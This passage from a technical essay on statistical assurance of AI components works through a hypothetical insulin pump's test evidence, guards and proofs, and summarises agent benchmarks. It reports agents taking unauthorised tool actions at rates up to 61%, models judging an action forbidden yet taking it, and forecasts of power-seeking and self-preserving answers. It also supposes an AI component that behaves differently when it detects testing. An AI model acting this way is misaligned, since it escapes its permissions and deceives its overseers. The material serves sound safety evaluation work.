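The same calculation applies to self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a death. Strigini (2021) calculates that this would take 100 cars 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles per hour. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

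By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on American public roads, according to Zhao and colleagues. Even if none of those miles had involved a death, the 95% upper bound on the death rate would have been 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, the bound would still be nearly three times the human rate.

Fleet mileage is much better evidence about common events. If some kind of minor crash happens once in 100,000 miles, a fleet will have about 200 in 20 million miles, enough to estimate the rate to within about 14%. It is hard to infer the rate of deaths from the rate of minor crashes, because a car could have fewer minor crashes than a human driver and still have a rare fault that kills. Zhao and colleagues reject a similar inference, in which a developer extrapolates the falling rate at which human drivers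 have to take over and treats the trend as evidence of safety.

Waymo had also simulated more than ten billion miles. If those miles counted in full and none had ended in a death, they would satisfy Kalra and Paddock's requirement 36 times over. Few people would accept that result, because it depends on how faithfully the simulator reproduces rare and deadly situations. The pump's manufacturer relies on the same kind of evidence.

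A crash record counts only harm, so it leaves out excessive commands that happened to do none and does not measure bounded authority. A pump maker with ten million patient-days of use and no reported deaths would have evidence about deaths, but little about how often the network's insulin requests were too high, unless the pumps recorded every request.

### Adding what engineers knew before the tests

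The classical bound doesn't depend on what the engineers knew before testing, so the same test results give the same bound for a program that experts checked line by line and one written overnight. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge. Before the tests, the assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate (the "prior"), and then uses the test results to update those probabilities. This gives the probability that the failure rate is below the bound.

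When the tests show no failures, the result depends heavily on the shape of the assessor's prior distribution, and few assessors could justify every detail of it. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) addresses the case of an expert who can make only a limited claim. Later researchers developed the approach under the name of conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the part of the prior they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the system has no faults". The method then gives the least favourable result that any prior consistent with that statement could produce.

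For the pump, let θ be the prior confidence that the network never breaks the limits on any day in the operational profile. A network without faults is certain to pass the tests. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, covers networks with faults, and the least favourable place for it is just above the bound p. Networks below the bound would satisfy the claim, and networks far above it would probably have failed a test. After n clean days:

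confidence that the rate is at most p = θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

With 10,000 clean days, the formula gives these bounds at 95% confidence:

| Prior confidence that the network has no faults | Bound per patient-day | Patient-days with a violating request, per day, among 50,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1 in 10,000 | 26 |
| 50% | 2.9 in 10,000 | 15 |
| 90% | 0.75 in 10,000 | 4 |

The claim is four times stronger than the rule of three gives when prior confidence is strong, but weaker when it is weak. An assessor who began with 95% confidence wouldn't need the tests, because they would already have the required confidence in any bound, however low. Much of the conclusion's strength can therefore come from the prior, which would need its own goal and evidence in the pump's assurance case.

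Zhao and colleagues use a slightly different prior for cars, because they doubt that anyone could distinguish a fault-free car from one with extremely rare faults. Their assessor starts with some confidence that the car is already 100 times safer than a human driver. If that prior confidence is 90%, the car needs 69 million fatality-free miles, instead of 275 million, to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human. If the prior confidence is 10%, it needs 476 million. No amount of fatality-free driving would support a claim that the car is more than 100 times safer, because the prior gives no grounds for one.

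Failures greatly increase the amount of testing this method requires. In one comparison, Zhao and colleagues assume 43 deaths and a target 20% better than human drivers. The classical calculation requires about 5 billion miles and the conservative one 79 billion, even with 90% prior confidence.

A small doubt about the prior can also outweigh a favorable safety analysis. Strigini (2025) considers a system whose analysis puts the chance of a mishap at 1 in 10 million per mission. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong, in which case the risk could be as high as 1 in 100. The overall risk could then be about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. Such doubt has a precedent in the early Space Shuttle software, which, according to Bishop and colleagues, had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, despite costly development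 and checking.

### Extending the claim one period at a time

Even a strong prior doesn't make it practical to test for the whole life of an aircraft fleet before the first sale. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the resulting circular problem, in which only large-scale use can resolve the uncertainty about safety, but that uncertainty is a reason not to allow large-scale use.

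Bootstrapping (unrelated to the statistical resampling method) avoids this circularity by initially requiring confidence in only a short period of operation. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains the method using airliners. An aircraft type may make 100 million to a billion flights in its lifetime, but tests before certification may provide only about a thousand. The authorities therefore initially need confidence in only the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If no failure occurs, those months provide evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

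According to Bloomfield and Rushby, an assessor who is 95% confident that a system has no faults, and who then sees it run for n hours without a failure, can expect another 10n hours without one. The first year of service might involve 100,000 hours across a handful of systems, so 10,000 hours of failure-free testing before release would cover it. That much testing is feasible.

Bishop and colleagues worked out how far each period can extend by assuming the failure rate that would most weaken the prediction. That rate is moderate, because a system that fails very rarely will probably survive the next period too, and one that fails often would have shown it already. To be 95% confident that a system will survive a next period as long as all its past operation, an assessor needs 82% prior confidence that it has no faults. The requirement rises to 92% for a period five times as long and 93%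 for one ten times as long.

For the pump, 92% prior confidence and 10,000 clean days would support a forecast of another 50,000 patient-days without a violating request, which is one day with 50,000 users or 100 days with 500. If those days are also clean, the total is 60,000 and the next horizon is 300,000. After four such periods, the total is about 13 million patient-days, and the next horizon is about three and a half years with 50,000 users. The calculation treats simulated days as equal to real ones throughout, which matters most in the first period, when all the evidence is simulated.

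As sales grow, the fleet reaches the horizon sooner. Bishop and colleagues show that if the fleet has grown steadily from nothing, a horizon of five times its past hours of operation lasts, in calendar time, only about one and a half times as long as the fleet has been in service. A sudden increase in production shortens that time further. A manufacturer that wanted to keep the same level of risk would have to limit sales growth to what the evidence supported.

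Early users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this ethically sound because the risk is tolerable from the first day and then falls. They also report that the safety engineer Philip Koopman objects to bootstrapping when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when engineers have good reason for their prior confidence. The 15-minute prediction above shows why he makes this distinction. Without prior confidence, each new period could be only about a nineteenth as long as all previous operation, so the manufacturer could hardly begin deployment.

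### Why a learned component may not earn the prior

For conventional software, prior confidence comes from examining how the software was designed and built. Engineers check that the specification meets the requirements, that the code meets the specification, and that nothing else in the code can do harm. There is some evidence that this works. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) say in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from software that failed to meet its safety requirements. The accidents involving software came from requirements that were wrong or incomplete, as with the Boeing 737 MAX.

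Checking a system this thoroughly requires understanding how it works in every circumstance, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider seldom feasible for learned behaviour. Without that understanding, "I am 92% confident that this network has no faults" is a guess, and putting it into the formulas would produce a number that looks precise.

Bishop and colleagues likewise do not expect substantial confidence that a mass-market self-driving car is free of faults. They suggest starting from a weaker claim, such as 80% confidence that the accident rate is below one in 100 million kilometres. In their example, this supports running a small test fleet for a limited time, with 90% confidence that no mishap will occur over a period three times as long as past operation. The approximation behind this figure holds only for about the first million kilometres.

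An engineer could perhaps learn enough about a network as small as the pump's to justify some prior confidence in it, but not from its training record alone. The guard is a more natural candidate for such confidence. Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest that a simple subsystem that brings a car to a safe stop may be open to conventional verification. Confidence in the pump's guard would support the claim about what the pump delivers, but not goal G7.

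Prior confidence in conventional systems isn't always justified either. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where thorough assessment before operation turned out to be badly wrong.

### What every formula takes for granted

All these calculations are valid only if the test days follow the operational profile and are independent of one another. The system in use must be the one tested, and it must keep behaving as it did in the tests. Whoever or whatever judges the tests must recognise every violation. In the pump's argument, goal G9 covers the profile and independence, and G10 covers the network version. The argument has no goals yet for stable behaviour or for recognising every violation.

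An error in the profile can weaken the bound the most. The reviewer in the earlier example found that the simulated sensor never loses contact. Suppose real sensors lose contact on 2% of patient-days. Run R1 then bounds the violation rate only on the other 98%, and the rate on dropout days could be anywhere from zero to one. The overall bound rises to about 2 in 100, nearly 70 times higher than before, and a million more days in the same simulator would barely change it. Among 50,000 users, about 1,000 could have a violating request each day.

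If the profile changes after the tests, some of the old evidence may still count. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a numerical example for self-driving cars. An assessor is 90% confident that a new setting is no harder than the old one, and the car has completed 200 clean scenarios in the new setting. With no evidence from the old setting, the conservative confidence is 84%. A thousand clean scenarios in the old setting raise it to about 90%, where it levels off because of the assessor's doubt about whether the settings are comparable.

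Dependence between tests makes a clean run more likely, so the true bound is higher than the calculated one. Salako and Zhao consider an extreme case in which every test has the same outcome as the one before. A network that violates the limits on 3 in 10,000 days would then have a 99.97% chance of passing any number of tests, and the whole run would provide no more evidence than a single test. Such dependence can arise if every test is too easy or the judge misses failures.

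Salako and Zhao also modelled an assessor with only a 5% belief that successive test outcomes tend to agree. As clean tests accumulate, the assessor's conservative confidence rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. This happens because even a good system with a tiny failure rate becomes less likely to pass every test as a run of independent tests gets longer, while a bad system in dependent tests may be just as likely to pass a run of any length. Preliminary results show a much weaker effect if the assessor allows some chance that the system has no faults at all. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the analysis to systems that fail occasionally, and reports cases in which a record without failures gives less confidence than a record with some.

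When the manufacturer changes the network, the classical count restarts. Bayesian methods can carry some evidence across if the assessor has grounds to think the new version is no worse, but even modest doubt adds a lot of testing. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, a car has completed the required 69 million clean miles when its maker updates the software. If the assessor is 99% sure that the update did no harm, the new version needs another 19 million miles. At 80%, it needs 170 million. This is more than the original car needed because the assessor had strong prior confidence in that car, but knows only that the new version is probably no worse. Cars on public roads receive updates while they collect their mileage, so a fleet total usually mixes several versions.

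An unchanged system can still change its behaviour over time. Suppose the pump is restarted at the beginning of each simulated day, and it has a memory fault that appears only after two months of continuous running. Run R1 could contain a million days and never trigger the fault. The bound would then apply only to a pump's first day after a restart. Similarly, if an AI component could tell tests from real use and behaved differently in each, its clean record would bound only its behaviour in tests.

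Finally, a judge that misses half of all violations at random doubles the bound, from 3 to 6 in 10,000. If it always misses one kind of violation, the tests set no bound on that kind. For example, a program that compared each request only with the hourly rate in L1 would miss every breach of the four-hour total in L2.

Judging the pump's requests is mostly arithmetic, but in a car, analysts may have to work out what would have happened if a safety monitor had not braked. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe how analysts reconstruct this missing outcome from logs and simulation, and they warn that the answer depends on the model. Their main result concerns records that show when a monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. Claims based on such records can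 be dangerously optimistic even when analysts make cautious assumptions to compensate for the missing detail.

The pump has a similar problem. Whether a request breaks L2 depends on how much insulin the pump delivered over the previous four hours, which depends on whether the guard was on during the simulation. With the guard off, one excessive dose also lowers the simulated patient's glucose, which changes every later request. The report on run R1 therefore has to state whether the guard was on, or a reader can't tell what the manufacturer counted to get 10,000 clean days.

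## What experiments on AI components have measured

Most recent experiments on AI components have involved agents, which are language models with tools to read files, send messages or change records. An agent's permissions correspond to the pump's limits L1 to L3. The violation rates measured on agents don't apply to a small glucose network. But researchers have repeated these tests, reworded them and compared forecasts with later results, and this work shows how far a sampled test of an AI component can be trusted.

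### Variation between runs

Serdar and Mertayak (2026), in *SteerBench-Work*, tested how well language models decide whether an agent should go ahead with an action. They wrote 106 workplace scenarios. In each, the model reads a request, an agent's proposed action and the available evidence, then allows or blocks the action. They ran each scenario five times with each of 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, for 15,900 trials in all.

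DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning off, gave the right answer in a majority of its five trials in 99 of the 106 scenarios, more than any other combination, but it was right all five times in only 84. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at its minimal reasoning setting, had a correct majority in 98 scenarios and was right all five times in 97. Running each scenario once would hardly have revealed this difference in consistency, because average single-trial accuracy was 92% for DeepSeek and 93% for Gemini.

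A majority vote can also hide violations. Serdar and Mertayak's error rate for unsafe actions counts a scenario as an error only if at least three of the model's five answers wrongly allow the action. A model that allows a forbidden payment in two of five trials is therefore counted as making no error in that scenario, although an agent that relied on it might make the payment 40% of the time.

A model's overall violation rate can be steady from one round to the next. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 648 tasks to 13 models, for a total of 25,207 runs. They counted a violation whenever an agent made a tool call that was on a prepared list of unauthorised calls. Over four rounds, the standard deviation of each model's violation rate was below two percentage points.

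Most of the variation was between tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed a violation in 57% of runs. If the four runs of each task had been independent, about 97% of tasks would have had at least one violation, but only 66% did. Under the beta model from the previous section, the correlation between runs of the same task is roughly 0.8, so four runs of one task provide about as much information as 1.2 runs of different tasks. For Mistral Small 3.1, which had a violation rate of 25%, the correlation is about 0.6. These figures suggest that assuming a low correlation would be hard to defend for an agent with a clean record.

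In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) turned off random sampling in all their experiments by setting the temperature to zero, although rounding differences can still cause some variation. If the deployed agent samples its outputs, such a test measures a different system from the one people will rely on.

### How often agents exceed their permissions

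Published rates of unpermitted action run from zero to more than half, largely because researchers choose different tasks and count different things.

In SteerBench-Work, the models wrongly allowed an unsafe action in 1.0% of cases (15 of 1,500) and wrongly blocked authorised work in 28.1% (471 of 1,677). Eighteen of the 30 combinations allowed no unsafe action, but each was tested on only 50 scenarios where it should have blocked the action. With no errors in 50 random cases, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is still 5.8%. Pooling the combinations provides less evidence than 1,500 independent cases would, because all 30 were tested on the same 50 scenarios.

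Those scenarios may also have been unusually easy. Nearly half retell public incidents, such as Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering welfare payments, and the models were right on 98.5% of these. When Serdar and Mertayak kept the outline of an incident but changed the evidence so that the action was authorised, accuracy fell to 63.8%. Some models may have recognised the story and ignored the evidence, but the gap between the two groups also depends on the labels. It shrinks from about 35 points to about four when the majority view of three independent raters replaces the benchmark's own labels.

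Xu and Wu (2026), in *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, found that no agent successfully used a forbidden tool in 840 runs. They gave two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 a set of 14 office tasks, such as processing invoices. Each task set a target that the agent couldn't reach within the rules and offered a forbidden tool that would complete the last item.

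Xu and Wu give 95% upper limits of 3.5% for groups of 84 runs and 5.2% for groups of 56, but each group consists of the same 14 tasks repeated six or four times. If repeats of a task always agree, the limit for each group is 19%. In some versions, a message tempted the agent by telling it that using the forbidden tool would count towards the target, but the agent had usually set the item aside by then. Only 30 runs tested whether an agent that knew this would use the tool while the item was still open. Even if those 30 runs were independent, the limit would be 9.5%.

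Cao and colleagues found much higher violation rates, from 3% to 61% across the 13 models, and from 43% to 61% among those that completed at least 90% of their tasks. If each task counts as one independent case, the margin of error on Claude's 57% is about four points either way. That margin applies only to tasks like these, which the researchers built around a tempting shortcut, and not to ordinary use. Their automatic check accepted a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took the shortcut. One of the two models in those trials, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, later had the highest violation rate, perhaps partly because its failures helped select the tasks. Cao and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often violations happen in practice.

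The two studies also define permission differently. Xu and Wu's agents had a written rule against using a named tool. Cao and colleagues also count breaches of unwritten professional norms, such as searching a manager's mailbox for material when asked to draft an email. An agent can do that without breaking any written rule, so an assurance case needs to list what the component may not do before anyone counts violations.

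#### Wording, tools and reasoning effort

Yu and colleagues measured how much the rate moves when the situation changes. They tested two older models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, on 1,500 generated scenarios, and counted both attempted and completed transfers that the rules prohibited. These are the results when the models had tools:

| Pressure in the scenario | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
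| None (baseline) | 63% ± 8.8 | 0% |
| Ambiguity | 85% ± 6.4 | 76% ± 8.1 |
| Complexity | 82% ± 6.9 | 57% ± 9.2 |
| Authority | 44% ± 9.3 | 26% ± 8.0 |
| Utility | 12% ± 4.2 | 18% ± 6.5 |

Yu and colleagues report 50 scenarios for each condition, which would give wider margins than these, about 13 points either way for the 63%. A tester who tried Mistral 7B only in the baseline condition would have seen no violations and calculated an upper bound of about 6%, but the rate under ambiguity was 76%. The bound would have been correct for the baseline scenarios but would have failed under ambiguity, which the tests left out, just as the pump's bound failed when the simulator left out sensor dropouts.

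The software around a model also affects its violation rate. When Cao and colleagues put Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in a framework that plans before acting, its violation rate fell from 61% to 8%. However, the share of violation-free runs that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%, so much of the improvement may come from the agent getting less done. The same framework raised the violation rate of the small Llama 3.1 8B from 12% to 21%.

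The evidence on reasoning effort is mixed. Xu and Wu found no violations at either the low or the maximum setting. In SteerBench-Work, more reasoning raised GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy from 59% to 76% and lowered Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's from 93% to 83%, but almost all the change was in how they handled authorised work. No model's count of wrongly allowed actions changed by more than two in 50.

#### Requests and effects

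Few of these experiments separate an agent's attempts from its successes. Bouke (2026) audited 102 evaluations of agents in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* and found that 79 did not distinguish a blocked attempt from a successful one. The difference can be large. According to Bouke, one model in the experiments by Yu and colleagues attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs but completed them in 41%. In another evaluation, agents attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three.

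Xu and Wu found no violations, but they counted only the calls that their test environment accepted. Their result therefore covers delivered effects, not the requests that the pump's goal G7 concerns. Bouke reports that an earlier version of their paper noted more probing of the rules at maximum effort, which a count of accepted calls leaves out. Bouke also suggests that they may have found no violations because the environment blocked the forbidden tool. This fits poorly with the current version, which says that the tool would have completed the item and that agents in the 30 runs could still have used it.

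### Whether a stated judgement predicts the action

In SteerBench-Work, models judge actions they read about but never carry them out. Testing judgement is quicker and safer than giving an agent real tools, and developers could use it in place of testing behaviour if models also refrain from the actions they call forbidden. The evidence so far gives little support for the idea that they do.

Bouke reports that in experiments by Yu and colleagues, violations reached 85% when the model had tools but were absent when it could only write text, so a tester who looked only at what the model wrote would have had no warning of them.

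In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of three models whose weights are public to find out why a model's actions can contradict its judgements. They presented each scenario in two forms. In one, the model judged whether a proposed action, which was always possible but against the rules, should be allowed or blocked. In the other, it chose its next action from a list of tool calls. All three models sometimes judged that the action should be blocked but still scored it higher than the alternatives.

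Chen and colleagues tested one explanation, that the model loses the relevant information by the time it chooses. They trained a simple classifier to recognise unsafe cases from the model's internal state during judgement, then applied it to the internal state during action. At its best, the classifier scored between 0.76 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so much of the information was still present when the model acted.

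The researchers then altered the models' internal state directly. Strongly pushing the judgement towards "block" shifted action preference less than 11% as much as a change designed to alter the action. When a model made the judgement and then the choice in a single sequence, pushing the judgement affected the choice no more than a random change of the same size, within the margin of error. The models appear to use partly separate internal processes to judge and to choose, so training a model to recognise forbidden actions may not do much to stop it from taking them.

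Chen and colleagues tested models of 24 to 32 billion parameters on 60 held-out scenarios, measuring preference scores rather than executed actions. Their results show that judgement and action can differ, but not how often they do in a working agent.

Agents' decisions to stop searching can also differ from what they say about their evidence. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) compares the two using a measure that is zero in expectation if an agent simply stops after a certain time, and positive if it stops because of the evidence. For every model working unaided, the 95% upper limit was below 0.06. The experiment concerned wasted searches rather than forbidden actions, but it is another reason to test what an agent does as well as what it says.

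In an assurance case, a test of stated judgements can support a goal about a reviewer, such as "The model identifies forbidden actions in scenarios of this kind", but not a goal about what an agent requests. The distinction is useful because some developers use one model to review another's actions. The reviewing model's judgement then has an effect only if other software enforces it.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

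All these experiments tested for behaviour common enough to appear in a few hundred or a few thousand runs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast behaviour too rare to appear in testing.

Their method uses more information than a count of failures. A test that ends without a violation may have come close to one, and a language model's output probabilities can reveal how close. For each prompt, the researchers measure p, the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises and spreads out very small probabilities. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score often falls roughly in a straight line:

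log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line. For example, they can use a test of 1,000 prompts to forecast the score that only one prompt in 100,000 would exceed.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance and used samples of 100 to 1,000 to forecast how likely the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts was to elicit the instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. They also forecast how often system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions.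 These forecasts were more accurate, missing the highest probability of such an answer by an average of 0.05. However, a multiple-choice answer may not predict what an agent does with tools.

The test prompts and the later prompts in these experiments came from the same source. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used the method on real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among another 2,050. That forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although the second set was only about eight times as large as the first.

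Schwarzer and Niekum attribute the errors to three causes. Chance affects which high scores appear in the test, and usually makes the forecast slightly too high. The true relationship may also curve away from the line in either direction. The prompts in use may include a rare, riskier kind missing from the test, which makes the forecast too low. No way of fitting the line can correct this error if the common prompts contain no information about the rare ones.

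The pump's manufacturer could adapt the method by recording the highest rate the network requests on each simulated day. Suppose this peak exceeds 1.8 units per hour on one day in 100, 2.1 on one day in 1,000 and 2.4 on one day in 10,000. Each tenfold drop in frequency adds 0.3, so a line extended through these points reaches the limit of 3 units per hour, L1, at one day in a million. That is 300 times rarer than the 3 in 10,000 that goal G7 allows. But if the simulator leaves out sensor dropouts, and the network makes much larger requests on days with dropouts, the line doesn't predict those requests. The one-in-a-million figure depends on an extra goal, that the trend continues beyond the data, and run R1 can't support that goal.

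A forecast is more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If the line reaches the limit at one day in 20,000, the manufacturer has reason to investigate even though nothing went wrong in the run. A favourable forecast is weaker evidence, because the missing situations would raise the true risk.

Schwarzer and Niekum also trained models to make the forecast more accurate, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two controlled settings. For the pump, such retraining would restart the count of clean days.

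### Random sampling and directed search

Random sampling from the operational profile gives an estimate of the violation rate, but it needs a very large sample if violations are rare. Directed search is much better at finding them. In red teaming, for instance, people or programs deliberately look for inputs that make a model fail and adjust their approach to what works. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that this shifts testing towards prompts that cause failures, so the results no longer show how likely failures are under the original distribution. If a red team finds 40 violations in 100 attempts, 40% is the violation rate for the red team's prompts and doesn't estimate the rate in operation.

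Importance sampling is one way to search for rare failures and still estimate their probability. Testers sample from a version of the model that fails more often, then give each failure a lower weight to correct for this. For example, if a harmful response has a probability of 20% in the altered model and 0.002% in the original, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports estimates of probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. With ordinary sampling, 500 samples would have only about a 5% chance of including even one such response. The method estimates the risk for a given prompt, so testers would still need to know which prompts people will use.

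Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability that a prompt will produce extreme output by searching across prompts in stages. Each stage keeps the prompts with the most extreme results and generates similar ones, and the estimate is the product of the probabilities of passing each stage. If two stages each keep the top tenth, and 30% of the next set reaches the target, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. They tested 12 models for excessively long output, and ten of them also for repetitive output, with as few as 200 evaluations. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution based on another model's vocabulary, and they warn that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour would occur in use.

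In the pump's assurance case, random sampling belongs under goal G7, which states a rate of excessive requests for a given profile and network version. Singh (2026) argues in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that tests completed before approval cannot bound behaviour that changes afterwards, so the claim in G7 is also limited in time.

Directed search is mainly a source of challenges to the assurance case. Suppose a search program finds twelve glucose readings that make the network request forty units per hour. This example disproves the original version of G7, which said "never". The rewritten version still holds unless such readings are common enough in profile P1 to push the rate above 3 in 10,000 days. Engineers can then investigate whether they are, and can use the example as a difficult test for the guard. If the readings are realistic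 but profile P1 could never produce them, the reviewer should challenge the profile.

A search that finds no failures supports only a narrow goal, such as "Search method M found no excessive request in ten million attempts". Jones and colleagues note that a search can miss failures by looking in the wrong places or stopping at a poor solution, and can also find failures too rare to occur in use. The manufacturer therefore can't apply the rule of three to those ten million attempts.

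The balance between the two methods also depends on who controls the inputs. Nobody chooses a patient's glucose readings to make the pump fail, so a random sample of realistic days models its use reasonably well. An agent that reads email receives text from strangers, and some of them may keep trying different messages until one makes it misbehave. For that agent, a directed search may represent real use better than a random sample of last year's messages.

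## What analysis and proof of a guard can establish

Goal G1 is that the pump never delivers insulin outside limits L1 to L3. This goal depends on the guard, because no finite run of tests on the network can support "never". Engineers can prove that some facts about the guard hold for every request, including untested ones, but a proof covers only part of what the safety case has to show.

### How a guarded system works

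In a guarded system, the AI component makes requests and the guard checks each one. If the component fails or the guard can't use its requests, control passes to a fallback, a simpler controller that keeps the system safe.

So far, the pump's only fallback is to stop when a glucose reading is missing. This satisfies all three limits, but it could make the patient seriously ill if the sensor sent no readings all night. Suppose the manufacturer adds a background rate in version 1.5 of the guard. If readings have been missing for half an hour and the last one was 70 or higher, the pump delivers 0.8 units per hour, which the patient's doctor sets. The guard checks this rate against L1 and L2 like any other.

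The arrangement is much older than today's AI components. Chemical plants have long used one control system to run the process and a separate safety system, with its own sensors and valves, to shut it down. The international standard for such safety systems, IEC 61511, was first published in 2003, with a second edition in 2016. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller runs a machine while a simple monitor watches it. The monitor hands over to a simple controller while that controller can still bring the machine back to safety, because it may be too late once a limit is broken.

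In 2017 the standards body ASTM International published F3269, which described how to bound the behaviour of unmanned aircraft containing functions too complex to verify in the usual way. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the 2017 edition as an endorsement of guards. ASTM revised the standard in 2021 and extended it to aircraft in general.

*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer and colleagues, 2020) describes an early demonstration based on the 2017 edition. A neural network guided a taxiing aircraft while several different run-time monitors checked that the system was still safe. The system remained safe even when the network had defects. The demonstration showed that engineers could build such a system and that it worked in the cases they tried, but it gave no failure rate.

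### What the argument has to show

A guard keeps a component within its limits only if six conditions hold. The table lists, for each condition, what the pump's manufacturer could prove and what it would have to analyse or test.

| Condition | Proof | Analysis | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request passes through the guard | No software path leads from the network to the motor except through the guard | Wiring, shared memory and service modes | Attempts to command the motor by other routes |
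| The limits are the right ones | None | How patients respond to insulin, and which dangers the limits miss | Clinical trials |
| The guard is correct | Its code keeps to the limits for every input | Whether the formal limits express what the doctors meant | The installed program on the real chip |
| The guard acts in time | It meets its deadlines in a timed model | The longest time the code can take on that chip | Measured delays, including the motor's |
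| The fallback is safe | The background rate stays within the limits | How long a patient can stay on it | Clinical trials |
| No single fault disables the network and the guard together | No fault on a stated list does so in a model | Shared sensors, power, chips and design errors | Deliberately injected faults |

The proof of L1 must cover "every possible request", including values that aren't numbers. The guard cuts any rate above three units per hour to three. In the usual computer format for decimals, dividing zero by zero gives a special value called "not a number", and checking whether that value is above three returns "false", so the guard would pass it on to the motor. A tester who tried rates of four, forty and four hundred would miss this, but an attempted proof would fail at that case. The engineer could then change the rule to accept only rates from zero to three and replace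 everything else with zero.

L2, the limit of eight units in any four hours, is a little harder to prove because the guard acts only once every five minutes. Four hours contain 48 of these steps. The guard subtracts what the pump delivered in the last 47 steps from eight units and allows no more than the remainder in the next, so every run of 48 whole steps stays within the limit. The remainder can't be negative, because those 47 steps were part of an earlier run that met the limit.

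A four-hour period can also begin partway through a step. Suppose it begins after a fraction f of a step has passed. Let A be the total for the 48 steps starting with that one, and B the total for the 48 steps starting with the next. If the motor delivers steadily during each step, then:

total over the period = (1 − f)A + fB

Both A and B are at most eight, so their weighted average is too, and L2 holds for every four-hour period and every sequence of requests.

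This proof relies on steady delivery. If the motor delivers each step's insulin in a burst, a four-hour period could include a late burst from one step and an early burst from the forty-eighth step after it. That period would contain 49 bursts and up to 8.25 units, so L2 would be false even though the guard's rules were the same. Steady delivery is a property of the motor, and the manufacturer has to establish it on a test bench.

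Different claims suit different proof tools. Yan and colleagues use a model checker, which explores every state a model can reach, to check properties such as never getting stuck. They use a probabilistic model checker to calculate the chance of an event in the model, and a theorem prover to check mathematical arguments, including ones that involve real numbers. If a requirement changes, an engineer has to restate it by hand before the tools can check it.

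Timing matters most for L3, which forbids delivery while the latest measured glucose is below 70. If the guard runs only every five minutes and a reading of 65 arrives just after it has run, the motor could deliver another quarter of a unit before the next check. The guard therefore has to run whenever a reading arrives. Engineers can use a timed model to prove that it does, but the proof depends on how long the code takes to run on the pump's chip, which they have to determine by analysis and measurement.

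To establish that every request passes through the guard, engineers have to look beyond the normal route to the motor. The pump might have a service function that runs the motor at full speed to fill a new tube. If a fault in the network's software could start that function, the motor could run without a request passing through the guard. Engineers use partitioning to isolate critical parts of a system from the rest. Bloomfield and Rushby count building the mechanisms that enforce this isolation among the hardest engineering problems in computing, and they advise against home-made ones.

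No proof can show that the limits themselves are right. If the sensor reads 75 when the patient's glucose is 55, a correct guard can let the pump deliver insulin without breaking L3, and the patient could collapse. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, stating what a system assumes about its environment is often the most error-prone part of engineering it.

### Multiplying the two failure rates

If the manufacturer can't prove that the guard always works, it can still calculate how often a violation will take effect:

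rate of violations that take effect = rate of violating requests × probability that the guard fails given such a request

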